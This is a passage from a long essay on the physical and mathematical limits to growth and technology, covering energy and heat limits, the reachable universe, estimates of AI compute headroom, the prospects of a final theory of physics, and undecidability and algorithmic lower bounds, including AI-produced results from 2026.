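Heat would be a problem on Earth much earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. If the energy came from fusion or another source besides sunlight, then after about 380 years of 2.3% annual growth, people would produce heat as fast as Earth absorbs it from the Sun. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so doubling the heat Earth must radiate would raise its absolute temperature by 19%, or roughly 50 °C. Further growth would require moving most energy use off the planet.

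The strength of materials limits how a civilization could collect sunlight. A solid shell around the Sun at Earth's distance would have to hold itself up against the Sun's gravity. The stress in such a shell, divided by its density, would be half the square of Earth's orbital speed, or about 4.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules per kilogram. Graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon and one of the strongest known materials, can withstand only about 6 × 10<sup>7</sup>. Better engineering could not raise this limit much, because strength comes from chemical bonds, and carbon bonds are already among the strongest. This limit rules out a solid shell but not a swarm of separate collectors, which would not need to support its own weight because each collector would be in its own orbit.

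The swarm would still need to get rid of its heat. To radiate the Sun's full output at 300 kelvin, it would need the surface area of a sphere 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit. At that temperature, the Sun could power 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> bit erasures per second. Halving the temperature would double the number of erasures but require 16 times the radiator area.

Expanding to other stars would not allow exponential growth to continue either. Growth of 2.3% a year would reach the Milky Way's output of around 10<sup>37</sup> watts in about 2,400 years, but the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could get to most of its stars in that time. A civilization that expands in all directions at the speed of light fills, after *t* years, a volume proportional to *t*<sup>3</sup>. That volume grows at a rate of 3/*t* a year, which falls below 2.3% after 130 years. From then on, resources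 can grow forever in an unchanging universe, but at an ever-lower percentage rate.

### The shrinking reachable universe

Distant galaxies are moving away at an accelerating pace, which limits how far a civilization can spread. A galaxy's redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, and it is larger for more distant galaxies. According to *A Map of the Universe*, no rocket or signal that leaves today can ever reach a galaxy with a redshift above 1.69. A signal sent now would eventually pass about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> of the some 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the observable universe, so about 97% of them are already out of reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 and notes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond it.

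How much matter a civilization could reach depends heavily on how fast it travels. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated the reachable mass at 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> kilograms for probes at half the speed of light and 2 × 10<sup>52</sup> kilograms at 99% of it. About 85% of this mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, and less than 1% is in stars. The boundary of the reachable region follows from the standard model of cosmology, but the speed of the probes and the use of dark matter are engineering assumptions. Delay reduces the reachable mass, and within about 100 billion years our small group of galaxies will be entirely cut off from its neighbours.

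If a civilization could turn all 2 × 10<sup>52</sup> kilograms into energy, it would have enough to erase about 10<sup>92</sup> bits at the present temperature of space, around 3 kelvin.

### Would it be better to wait?

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. The faint radiation that fills space will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin. One joule would then be enough for about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures as it is now. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore gather resources and then stay dormant until the universe is colder. They proposed this as a reason why astronomers see no aliens.

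Computing at 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin would be very slow, because a civilization as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10<sup>17</sup> years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. In a case that Sandberg and colleagues call more realistic, the civilization runs at 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin, below which cooling no longer helps much with errors. It could still erase around 300 million times as many bits per unit of energy as it could at the universe's current temperature.

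Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting until the universe is colder. They argue that the resource a civilization uses up is negentropy, the difference between a system's actual entropy and its maximum possible entropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. By Landauer's formula, erasure takes more energy in a warmer universe, but only if the civilization dumps its heat into the background radiation. It could instead transfer the entropy to its own matter, such as the cooler of two reservoirs at different temperatures, without losing anything it could have used later.

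This seems right. Bennett and colleagues show that the original argument wrongly assumed a store that could supply energy but could not absorb entropy. They accept that waiting would be worthwhile once a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it all to the same temperature. Until then, it has good reason not to wait, particularly since unclaimed matter keeps drifting out of reach. Both sides agree that the total amount of computation is limited, but they disagree about when to do it.

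### How much room is left for AI?

These limits are too remote to help much in predicting the coming decades. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, tries to estimate how far current AI is from them. It measures progress in "effective compute", roughly the computation needed to get the same results with today's software. It estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude, better chip technology about 6, and more chip production about 5 with energy collected on Earth or 14 with all of the Sun's energy, for a total of about 23 or 32.

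The production estimate is the firmest because the Sun's output is well measured. Forethought starts with AI chips using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply by about 3,000 times, and collecting all sunlight in space could increase it by another factor of a billion. The resulting estimate of 14 orders of magnitude is, if anything, too low. AI chips initially used between 3 and 10 billion watts, and the Sun's output is 16 or 17 orders of magnitude above that. The estimate is lower partly because Forethought leaves most of the energy for other uses. Whether anyone could build that many chips and collectors is a separate question.

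For chips, Forethought assumes that an arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, because sixteen bits go in, eight come out, and intermediate steps lose a few more. At Landauer's limit, this allows 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Forethought compares this with 10<sup>13</sup> for existing hardware, which is close to NVIDIA's figures for its 2026 Vera Rubin systems. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre full of them at 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule. That is 6.6 orders of magnitude below the limit, while Forethought calculated a gap of 6.5 before rounding.

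The assumption of ten erasures is much more doubtful. A conventional multiplier contains hundreds of transistors, and its gates lose information throughout the calculation. The circuit would have to be reversible inside to erase only the difference between its input and output, yet Forethought presents the figure as a limit for *non*-reversible computing.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient conventional chips could become. They assumed that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and that each switch uses at least ten times Landauer's minimum energy, because a transistor that stored a bit with less would be unreliable. They also counted the energy for charging the wires between transistors, which is much harder to reduce. Sampling from the plausible range of each quantity gave a central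 estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. This is about 200 times the efficiency of the best AI chips of 2023, and is the source of Forethought's figure of 2 orders of magnitude for current technology.

Ho and colleagues expect the energy per operation to rise with the square of the number of bits, so dividing their figures by four makes them comparable with Forethought's:

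| Hardware | 8-bit operations per joule | Improvement on 2026 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin data centre (NVIDIA) | 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> | – |
| Conventional chips, central estimate (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 170 times |
| Conventional chips, most optimistic switching costs and no wires (calculated from Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 40,000 times |
| Ten erasures at Landauer's limit (Forethought) | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4 million times |

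Without reversible circuits, chips could probably become 2 to 4.6 orders of magnitude more efficient, and 6 is too high. Reversible circuits could raise the limit well above 6. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate for conventional designs in about 15 years. Further progress would depend on a different kind of hardware.

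Forethought's estimate for software is the largest of its three for technology on Earth and has the weakest support. It compares the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns, which Forethought puts at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, with the 10<sup>29</sup> operations needed to train a hypothetical future model, which it called GPT-6 before any model had that name. If each operation were equally useful in both, the model would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because brains are not the best possible learners. People spend little of their lives studying, their data could be better, and their brains evolved through blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

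Several of these steps could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by at least that much, and Forethought admits that an operation in a model may be worth more or less than one in a brain. The first 5 orders of magnitude also depend on how much computation the hypothetical model uses. If Forethought had assumed that the model's developers would use ten times as much computation for the same result, its estimate of the room for improvement would have been ten times larger, even though the best possible software would be the same.

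The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgment about how much better than a brain a learner could be, which no law of physics determines. Limits on algorithms come from mathematics, and nobody has proved one for learning in general that engineers could use to measure how close they are. Software quite plausibly has several orders of magnitude of improvement left, since human brains show that learning with far less computation is possible. But the figure of 12 is a guess at an unknown limit, while physicists can calculate Landauer's limit.

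## Would a final theory of physics end new kinds of technology?

Every limit in the previous section comes from known physics, so new physics could in principle move it. Discoveries of new laws have also led to new kinds of technology. Electromagnetism led to the electric motor and the radio, and nuclear physics led to the reactor. If physicists found all the laws, no more new kinds of technology could come from discovering laws. Few such technologies may be left even now, because the undiscovered laws may concern things that no engineer can use.

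### What a final theory would be

The best-known advocate of a final theory was the physicist Steven Weinberg, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to show that electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force are two aspects of one force. The rules for atoms explain chemistry, and the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, explains atoms. Weinberg thought this chain of explanations has an end. In a 1993 book, quoted in Scientific American's *Nobel Laureate Steven Weinberg Still Dreams of Final Theory*, he hoped to find principles "that cannot be explained in terms of deeper principles". When Scientific American later interviewed him, he still expected a final theory to exist but was less confident that humans would discover it this century.

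Stephen Hawking was optimistic in a 1980 lecture that asked whether physicists would have a complete theory by the end of the century, but by 2002 he doubted that one exists. The leading candidate, M-theory, had turned out to be a collection of theories, each of which works only under certain conditions. *Godel and the End of Physics* (Hawking, 2002) adds that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, like the statements Kurt Gödel used to prove that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Storing information also takes energy, and storing too much in one place would create a black hole, so no model can be infinitely detailed.

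The analogy with Gödel's theorem doesn't seem strong enough to support Hawking's conclusion. The theorem limits what people can prove from a set of axioms, but it does not rule out axioms that are short and complete as laws of nature.

*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) gives a more technical reason for doubt. A theory that looks simple at large distances may contain infinitely many extra terms that matter only at tiny distances. If so, nobody could write the deepest laws down in full. Present evidence can't exclude this, because those terms barely affect experiments at larger distances.

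### Where the search stands in 2026

Physicists still have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, but AI can now give them much more help with the calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each of the 50 problems would take a leading human expert about a day, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of under $3 each, and found mistakes in several of the human answers.

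Chandrasekaran (2026) used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in an attempt at quantum gravity. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, he proposed a way to apply quantum theory directly to the geometry of a region of spacetime, and credited months of work with the model for several of the calculations and proofs. His central claim is that a region of bounded size has only finitely many independent quantum states. He selects these states by putting an upper limit on a "clock" that measures the region's size.

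Within a week, Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that the claim is unproven. In a simplified version of the theory, quantum fluctuations push the lowest possible clock reading towards infinity as one looks at finer detail, so no states would remain below the limit. If one subtracts the fluctuations, a simplified clock allows infinitely many states. Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, objects in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the null-cone paper assumes the central symmetry of general relativity instead of deriving it. He also points out that a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for a physical theory.

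AI had made no generally recognised major discovery in physics by the end of November, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. This could change quickly, but a correct theory of quantum gravity would still need evidence, which faster calculation does not supply.

### Are the laws of everyday matter already known?

We may be able to say a good deal about future technology without a final theory. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life, including chemistry, biology and present technology. These laws make up the "Core Theory", the Standard Model plus general relativity for weak gravity.

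His argument begins with effective field theory, a method for describing what happens below some energy Λ without knowing what happens above it. Unknown physics from above Λ appears only as extra terms divided by powers of Λ. A typical term changes a process at energy *E* by a fraction of about (*E*/Λ)<sup>2</sup>. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts per particle, while chemical reactions involve around 10 electronvolts or less. The unknown terms should therefore alter chemistry by something like

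(10 / 10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>−20</sup>.

That leaves the possibility of a particle nobody has noticed. Suppose a particle X can bounce off an electron. A property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry relates this process to one in which an electron and its antiparticle annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. So if X interacts appreciably with ordinary matter and is light enough, colliders should have made it.

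Detectors might miss X, but it would still speed up the decay of the Z boson, a heavy particle that decays faster if it has an extra particle to decay into. A collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured this decay. Expressed as a number of neutrino types, the result was 2.984 ± 0.008, which rules out a fourth. Carroll concludes that there is no unknown particle with less than half the Z's mass that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the about 10<sup>21</sup> that pass through a person in a lifetime, roughly one hits an atom.

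Similar limits apply to new forces. At distances beyond a tenth of a millimetre, any unknown force must be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between objects the size of people. At the scale of an atom, any unknown force must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

Carroll therefore expects technology to keep advancing without new particles. He says the last discovery in fundamental physics that anyone put to use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle found in 1947. Engineers have made progress since then by arranging known particles in cleverer ways. The particles left to find either decay almost instantly or interact too weakly for anyone to control.

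Doubts about a final theory only slightly weaken this argument. Infinitely many terms might make the deepest laws impossible to write down, but those terms become negligible at low energies. Even in the lecture where he gave up on a final theory, Hawking thought the Standard Model would be adequate for all practical purposes for at least another hundred years.

Carroll assumes that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold in everyday conditions. He admits that a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a cantaloupe would not. Page (2020) objects in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that there is virtually no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. This is true, but there is also no positive evidence that conscious beings depart from the theory, and brains contain the same kinds of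 atoms as everything else.

### What the argument leaves open

A more serious gap is that an advanced civilization could create conditions beyond the "everyday" ones. Carroll's argument allows for unknown physics in dark matter, in quantum gravity and at very high energies.

Quantum gravity should become important in collisions between individual particles near the Planck energy, which physicists calculate from the reduced Planck constant *ħ*, the speed of light *c* and the gravitational constant *G*:

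*E*<sub>P</sub> = √(*ħc*<sup>5</sup>/*G*) ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> electronvolts.

The Planck energy is 15 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> electronvolts reached by the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. It is about 2 billion joules, roughly the energy in a full tank of petrol, but a collider would have to put it all into one pair of particles. With the same magnets, the ring would need a circumference of about 2,500 light years, and the protons would radiate their energy away long before completing a lap. There may be better designs, but a device that needed such energies in ordinary use would be very hard to build.

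High-energy physics could still be useful if it left behind something that works at low energies. Many theories that unify the strong nuclear force with the electroweak force predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole and a mass of perhaps 10<sup>26</sup> electronvolts. In the early 1980s the physicists Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that a monopole could make protons decay without being used up. A supply of monopoles could in principle convert most of the mass of ordinary matter into energy, whereas nuclear fusion converts less than 1%.

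Nobody has found a monopole, and they may not exist. But colliders could not have made one so heavy, and Carroll's other limit only requires heavy particles to be rare. Unknown particles cannot outweigh the dark matter around us, so there can be at most about one monopole of this mass per 300 cubic kilometres. That is far too few to affect daily life, but monopoles might still be useful to a civilization that could collect or make them. Carroll's case is therefore much stronger for everyday life than for all possible technology.

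### Knowing the laws and knowing what follows from them

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough. By the late 1920s physicists had the quantum mechanics that governs its electrons, yet nobody could explain this effect, called superconductivity, until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did in 1957. An electron pulls nearby atoms slightly towards it, and the extra positive charge there attracts a second electron. This weak attraction binds electrons into pairs, which move together in a shared quantum state that small disturbances can't break up.

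As late as 1933, physicists did not know whether the current in a superconductor consisted of known particles. In *From BCS to the LHC*, Weinberg (2008) says the greatest achievement of BCS theory was to show that superconductivity needs no new particles or forces. Superconductors now produce the magnetic fields in hospital MRI scanners, so a new kind of technology came from laws that physicists already knew.

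In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the condensed-matter physicist Philip Anderson argued that even if simple laws govern everything, people may be unable to start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One reason is the amount of calculation required. To describe 300 quantum particles with two states each, an ordinary computer generally needs 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

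Physicists disagree about whether limited computing power is the only reason that fundamental laws can't tell us everything about how large systems behave. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) accepts that "more is different", but only because computers will never be big enough to work out that behavior from the laws. According to *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019), the supposedly fundamental laws are approximations, so they could not determine everything even with unlimited computing power. The dispute matters for philosophy but makes little difference to inventors, who have to search for useful arrangements of matter in either case.

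Anderson and Weinberg testified on opposite sides at a US Senate hearing about funding for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator that the government later cancelled. Anderson and his colleagues argued that its discoveries would be unlikely to help explain phenomena like superconductivity. Weinberg agreed but thought this was irrelevant, since particle physicists want to find the deepest laws. He also wrote that the knowledge from such experiments has no foreseeable practical use. His statement is good evidence for Carroll's view of technology because he was the leading champion of a final theory.

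### What a final theory would settle

A final theory could settle some large questions about what is possible:

- whether anything can travel faster than light, for example through a wormhole;
- whether monopoles exist, or some other means of turning ordinary matter into energy;
- whether dark matter has any interaction that a machine could use;
- how much information fits into a region of space, and how far gravity slows down the best possible computer;
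- whether empty space is stable or could decay into something else.

Somebody would still have to work out the answers, and for some of these questions the calculation might be too hard.

A final theory of physics would end only those new kinds of technology that depend on newly discovered laws. Engineers would still need experiments, simulations and theories suited to each subject to find out which material superconducts at room temperature, how to halt ageing, or how to build a molecular factory. The theory would be even less help with institutions, which Bostrom also counts as technology. It would set the limits of design space, the set of all possible inventions, but leave almost all of that space unexplored.

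### Corbet's mundane galaxy

The astronomer Robin Corbet thinks that technology stops advancing much sooner. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, he explains the lack of evidence for extraterrestrials by supposing that the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations, all of which have leveled off not very far above present human technology. They have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity and use no laws of physics unknown to us.

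His main reason is that new physics may not yield new devices. Thermodynamics and electromagnetism transformed technology, but he sees no clear way to use dark matter even if physicists identify the particle. He also suggests that civilizations may not want much more power, noting that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979.

Corbet accepts that slow interstellar travel may be feasible, so he has to explain why nobody has filled the galaxy with robotic probes. He proposes that civilizations stop exploring out of boredom and fear. In his illustrative model there are 100,000 civilizations, and each stops after it has met about 100 others, because another encounter is no longer worth the risk that its self-replicating probes turn dangerous. With probes travelling at 0.1% of the speed of light, this takes about 1.9 million years, and a typical civilization sees only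 0.1% of the galaxy. The figure of 100,000 isn't really an estimate, since it is roughly the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between one civilization and one for every plausible star.

Corbet's point about new physics fits Carroll's argument, but it does not imply a low plateau. Under known physics, a swarm of solar collectors could already supply a civilization with trillions of times as much energy as humanity uses. If nobody builds one, the reason must be cost, difficulty or lack of interest. As Corbet says, the laws of physics apply to every civilization, but motives can differ, and a single ambitious exception among 100,000 might be visible. He calls the claim about probes the weakest part of his argument.

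The silence is also poor evidence for a plateau because there may be very few civilizations. Corbet grants that this would naturally explain the silence if their technology was mundane. One merit of his hypothesis is that observers could refute it by finding a powerful beacon, a swarm of collectors around a star or an alien artifact in the solar system.

### "Moonshine" and other failed predictions

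Predictions that physics has little left to offer have a poor record. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles seemed to be firmly established. Within three years, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor nine years later. Hawking's forecasts are another example. White (2002) recalls in *The End of Physics?* that they became something of a cliché among physicists in the 1980s.

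This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember failed pronouncements better than ones that held up. In 1775, for example, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and no one has built a working one since.

Physics also had different gaps in Michelson's day. Nobody knew why the Sun shines, why atoms are stable or why elements combine as they do. Solving these mysteries about ordinary matter was bound to give people new ways to use it. Today's mysteries are about dark matter, the early universe and very high energies. Michelson also couldn't tell from his theories where they would stop working, whereas effective field theory gives Carroll an energy below which he has reason to trust the Core Theory.

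Rutherford's mistake is a bigger problem for Carroll and Corbet, because they too rely partly on being unable to imagine a use for new discoveries. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, which used more energy to bombard atoms than it released. He did not foresee that a neutron could split a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that could split others. Carroll and Corbet could be making the same kind of mistake about dark matter or monopoles.

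The neutron went from discovery to a working reactor in ten years, but it was easy to produce, lasted for minutes and reacted readily with ordinary nuclei. The Higgs boson, which physicists found in 2012 with a collider that cost billions of dollars, decays in about 10<sup>−22</sup> seconds.

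## Does endless mathematics mean endless capability?

Even with a final theory of physics, mathematics would remain unfinished, because no set of axioms and no computer program can settle every mathematical question. Some of the endless theorems could be useful, but technology could still have a ceiling, because a machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs. For some tasks, people already have a program that nobody can improve much.

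### Why nobody can finish mathematics

Some computer programs stop and others run forever. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that isn't the sum of two primes. It would stop only if such a number exists, so anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could settle whether there is one, and answer many other questions too. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

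Suppose somebody wrote a program H that takes the text of any program and outputs whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on its input and does the opposite of what H outputs, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

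Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is five years older, but it is easy to derive from Turing's result. Suppose mathematicians had a list of true axioms from which they could prove every truth about whole numbers, including whether each program stops. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one showing that a given program stops or that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so any list of true axioms must leave some truths unprovable. Gödel's own example was a statement about numbers that amounts to "nobody can prove this statement from these axioms". A proof would make the statement false, and true axioms can't prove a falsehood, so the statement is unprovable from these axioms and therefore true. Mathematicians can add it as a new axiom, but Gödel's method then produces another unprovable statement.

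Even very small programs can be hard to understand. As Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes, there is no general way to tell whether a machine that starts with a blank tape ever halts. (Computational Complexity is a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.) The Busy Beaver function, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that such a machine can take before halting if it has *n* internal states and writes only 0s and 1s. The best machine with two states, A and B, starts in A on a tape of 0s and follows these rules:

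- in A, on a 0, write 1, move right and switch to B;
- in A, on a 1, move left and switch to B;
- in B, on a 0, write 1, move left and switch to A;
- in B, on a 1, move right and halt.

It halts after six steps, leaving four 1s, so BB(2) = 6. The next three values are 21, 107 and 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved the last of these in 2024. BB(6) is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

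No program can calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*, because it could then determine whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for BB(*n*) steps, and no program can do that for every machine. Researchers have designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that nobody can use them to prove their own consistency. Nobody can then use them to prove that this machine runs forever, or to prove the value of BB for its number of states.

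### Why finite machines have a best program

Turing's proof applies to machines with unlimited memory. A machine with *S* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*S*</sup> possible states. If each state determines the next, the machine repeats itself forever once any state recurs, so a machine with 3 bits must halt or begin to repeat within 8 steps. A larger computer could in principle solve the halting problem for any such machine by simulating it for 2<sup>*S*</sup> steps.

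The program and its data have to fit into the *S* bits, so the machine can run at most 2<sup>*S*</sup> different programs. A bounded task has a finite list of possible inputs, a time limit and a way to score the results. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one of them gets the highest score possible for that task on that machine, even if nobody ever finds it. Physics limits how much memory a civilization can gather, so the same argument applies to all its computers together.

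The obvious reply is that 2<sup>*S*</sup> is so large that the limit hardly matters. A kilobyte of memory allows about 10<sup>2466</sup> programs. If testing each program required erasing only one bit, a civilization with enough energy for the 10<sup>92</sup> erasures calculated earlier could test every 305-bit program, which is about 38 characters of text. It could still be finding better programs after the last star had died, without having found the best one.

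This is a good reply to anyone who expects a civilization to find the best program by trying them all, but there can be far fewer worthwhile improvements than possible programs. If a program takes 10<sup>20</sup> steps, nobody can double its speed more than 66 times, because a 67th doubling would leave less than one step. If a program's score is a percentage, people can raise it by a full point at most 100 times. Progress on a bounded task must therefore stop or become very small after a modest number of improvements. Capability can grow forever only if there is an endless supply of new tasks that matter, and more theorems alone do not guarantee that.

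### Tasks that are already near their limit

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove how much work is unavoidable. Three items can be in six different orders. Comparing two items has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and sorting all three items sometimes takes three comparisons. In general, sorting *n* items by comparing them takes at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is 18,488,885. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 18,951,425, so the eighty years of research since then could have reduced the worst case by at most about 2.5%. Methods that sort by digits avoid this limit, but they still have to read every item.

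Quantum computers have limits too. Suppose one of *N* boxes contains a prize and the only way to find it is to look. An ordinary computer looks in about *N*/2 boxes on average. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs only about (π/4)√*N* looks, or 785,000 for a trillion boxes, and others later proved that no quantum algorithm can do better. A faster search is possible only if something about the boxes indicates where the prize is. In November 2026, AI proved a related limit that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured. The result rules out enormous quantum speedups for working out a yes-or-no property of a vast collection of random bits, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

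Such limits hold despite Blum's speedup theorem. In 1967 Manuel Blum showed how to construct a task for which every program has a much faster alternative, for example one that needs only 20 steps where the original needs a million. That alternative has a much faster alternative of its own, and so on forever. But each alternative is only guaranteed to be faster for inputs above some length, which may be more than any machine could store, and there is no general method for finding it. On a machine with *S* bits, the series also has to end, because only finitely many programs fit.

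Blum designed his task for the proof. For the many tasks where a computer can check an answer, Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that one program is at most a constant factor slower than any other. It runs all possible programs in turn, giving more time to the shorter ones, until one of them produces a correct answer. This rules out an endless series of growing speedups for those tasks. Levin's program is useless in practice, though, because the constant factor could be around 2<sup>1000</sup> if the fastest program is 1,000 bits long.

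### A faster way to connect towns

The autumn of 2026 is a good test of how much capability new mathematics brings, because AI produced so much of it. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had tried.

One of the best-known results of the following months is about minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company wants to join a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a method that takes time proportional to *m* × α, where *m* is the number of possible links and α is a number that grows extraordinarily slowly. It is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, according to Cristian, in *Can We Compute the Minimum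 Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed α in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A randomized method without α already existed, but computer scientists had looked for a deterministic one for decades. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (quoted in Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

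This is a major theoretical result, but a cable company would gain almost nothing from it. The first explicit guarantee for a linear-time method was 944 cost comparisons per link. Within days, Bosagh Zadeh (2026) reduced this to 5.824 in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*. He also gives a formula for a method from 2012. For a million towns and ten million links, the formula gives at most 5.7 comparisons per link.

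The capability arguably already existed in 2002, when Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved that its running time was within a constant factor of the fastest possible. Nobody knew how fast that was, but the 2026 proof implies that their method runs in linear time.

There is little left to gain, either. Any method has to look at every link, because a link it ignored might be the cheapest. Bosagh Zadeh proved that some networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link, so nobody can reduce the worst case by more than a factor of 3.55. Iman Gholami and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi's *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) comes similarly close to the limit for finding the shortest routes from one place to all others. Its method takes expected time proportional to *m* + *n* log log log *n* for *n* places. Even with 10<sup>80</sup> places, the triple logarithm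 is only about 3.

### Discoveries that establish a ceiling

Some discoveries show that a capability people might have hoped for does not exist. If a two-by-two table of numbers has *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. For the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table, the best known methods take roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations.

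In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a claim called VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic proved it on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Both proofs are in a form that a computer can check. The result means that any method of computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of 2<sup>Ω((log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>)</sup>, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant multiple.

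This limit is real, but the proven minimum is very low. With a constant of 1, a table with 1,000 rows needs at least about 3 million operations, and reading its million entries takes a third of that. The best known methods take about 10<sup>301</sup>, so it is still largely unknown how much they can be improved. The proof also doesn't rule out methods that beat this minimum by working on the individual bits of the numbers, as ordinary computers can.

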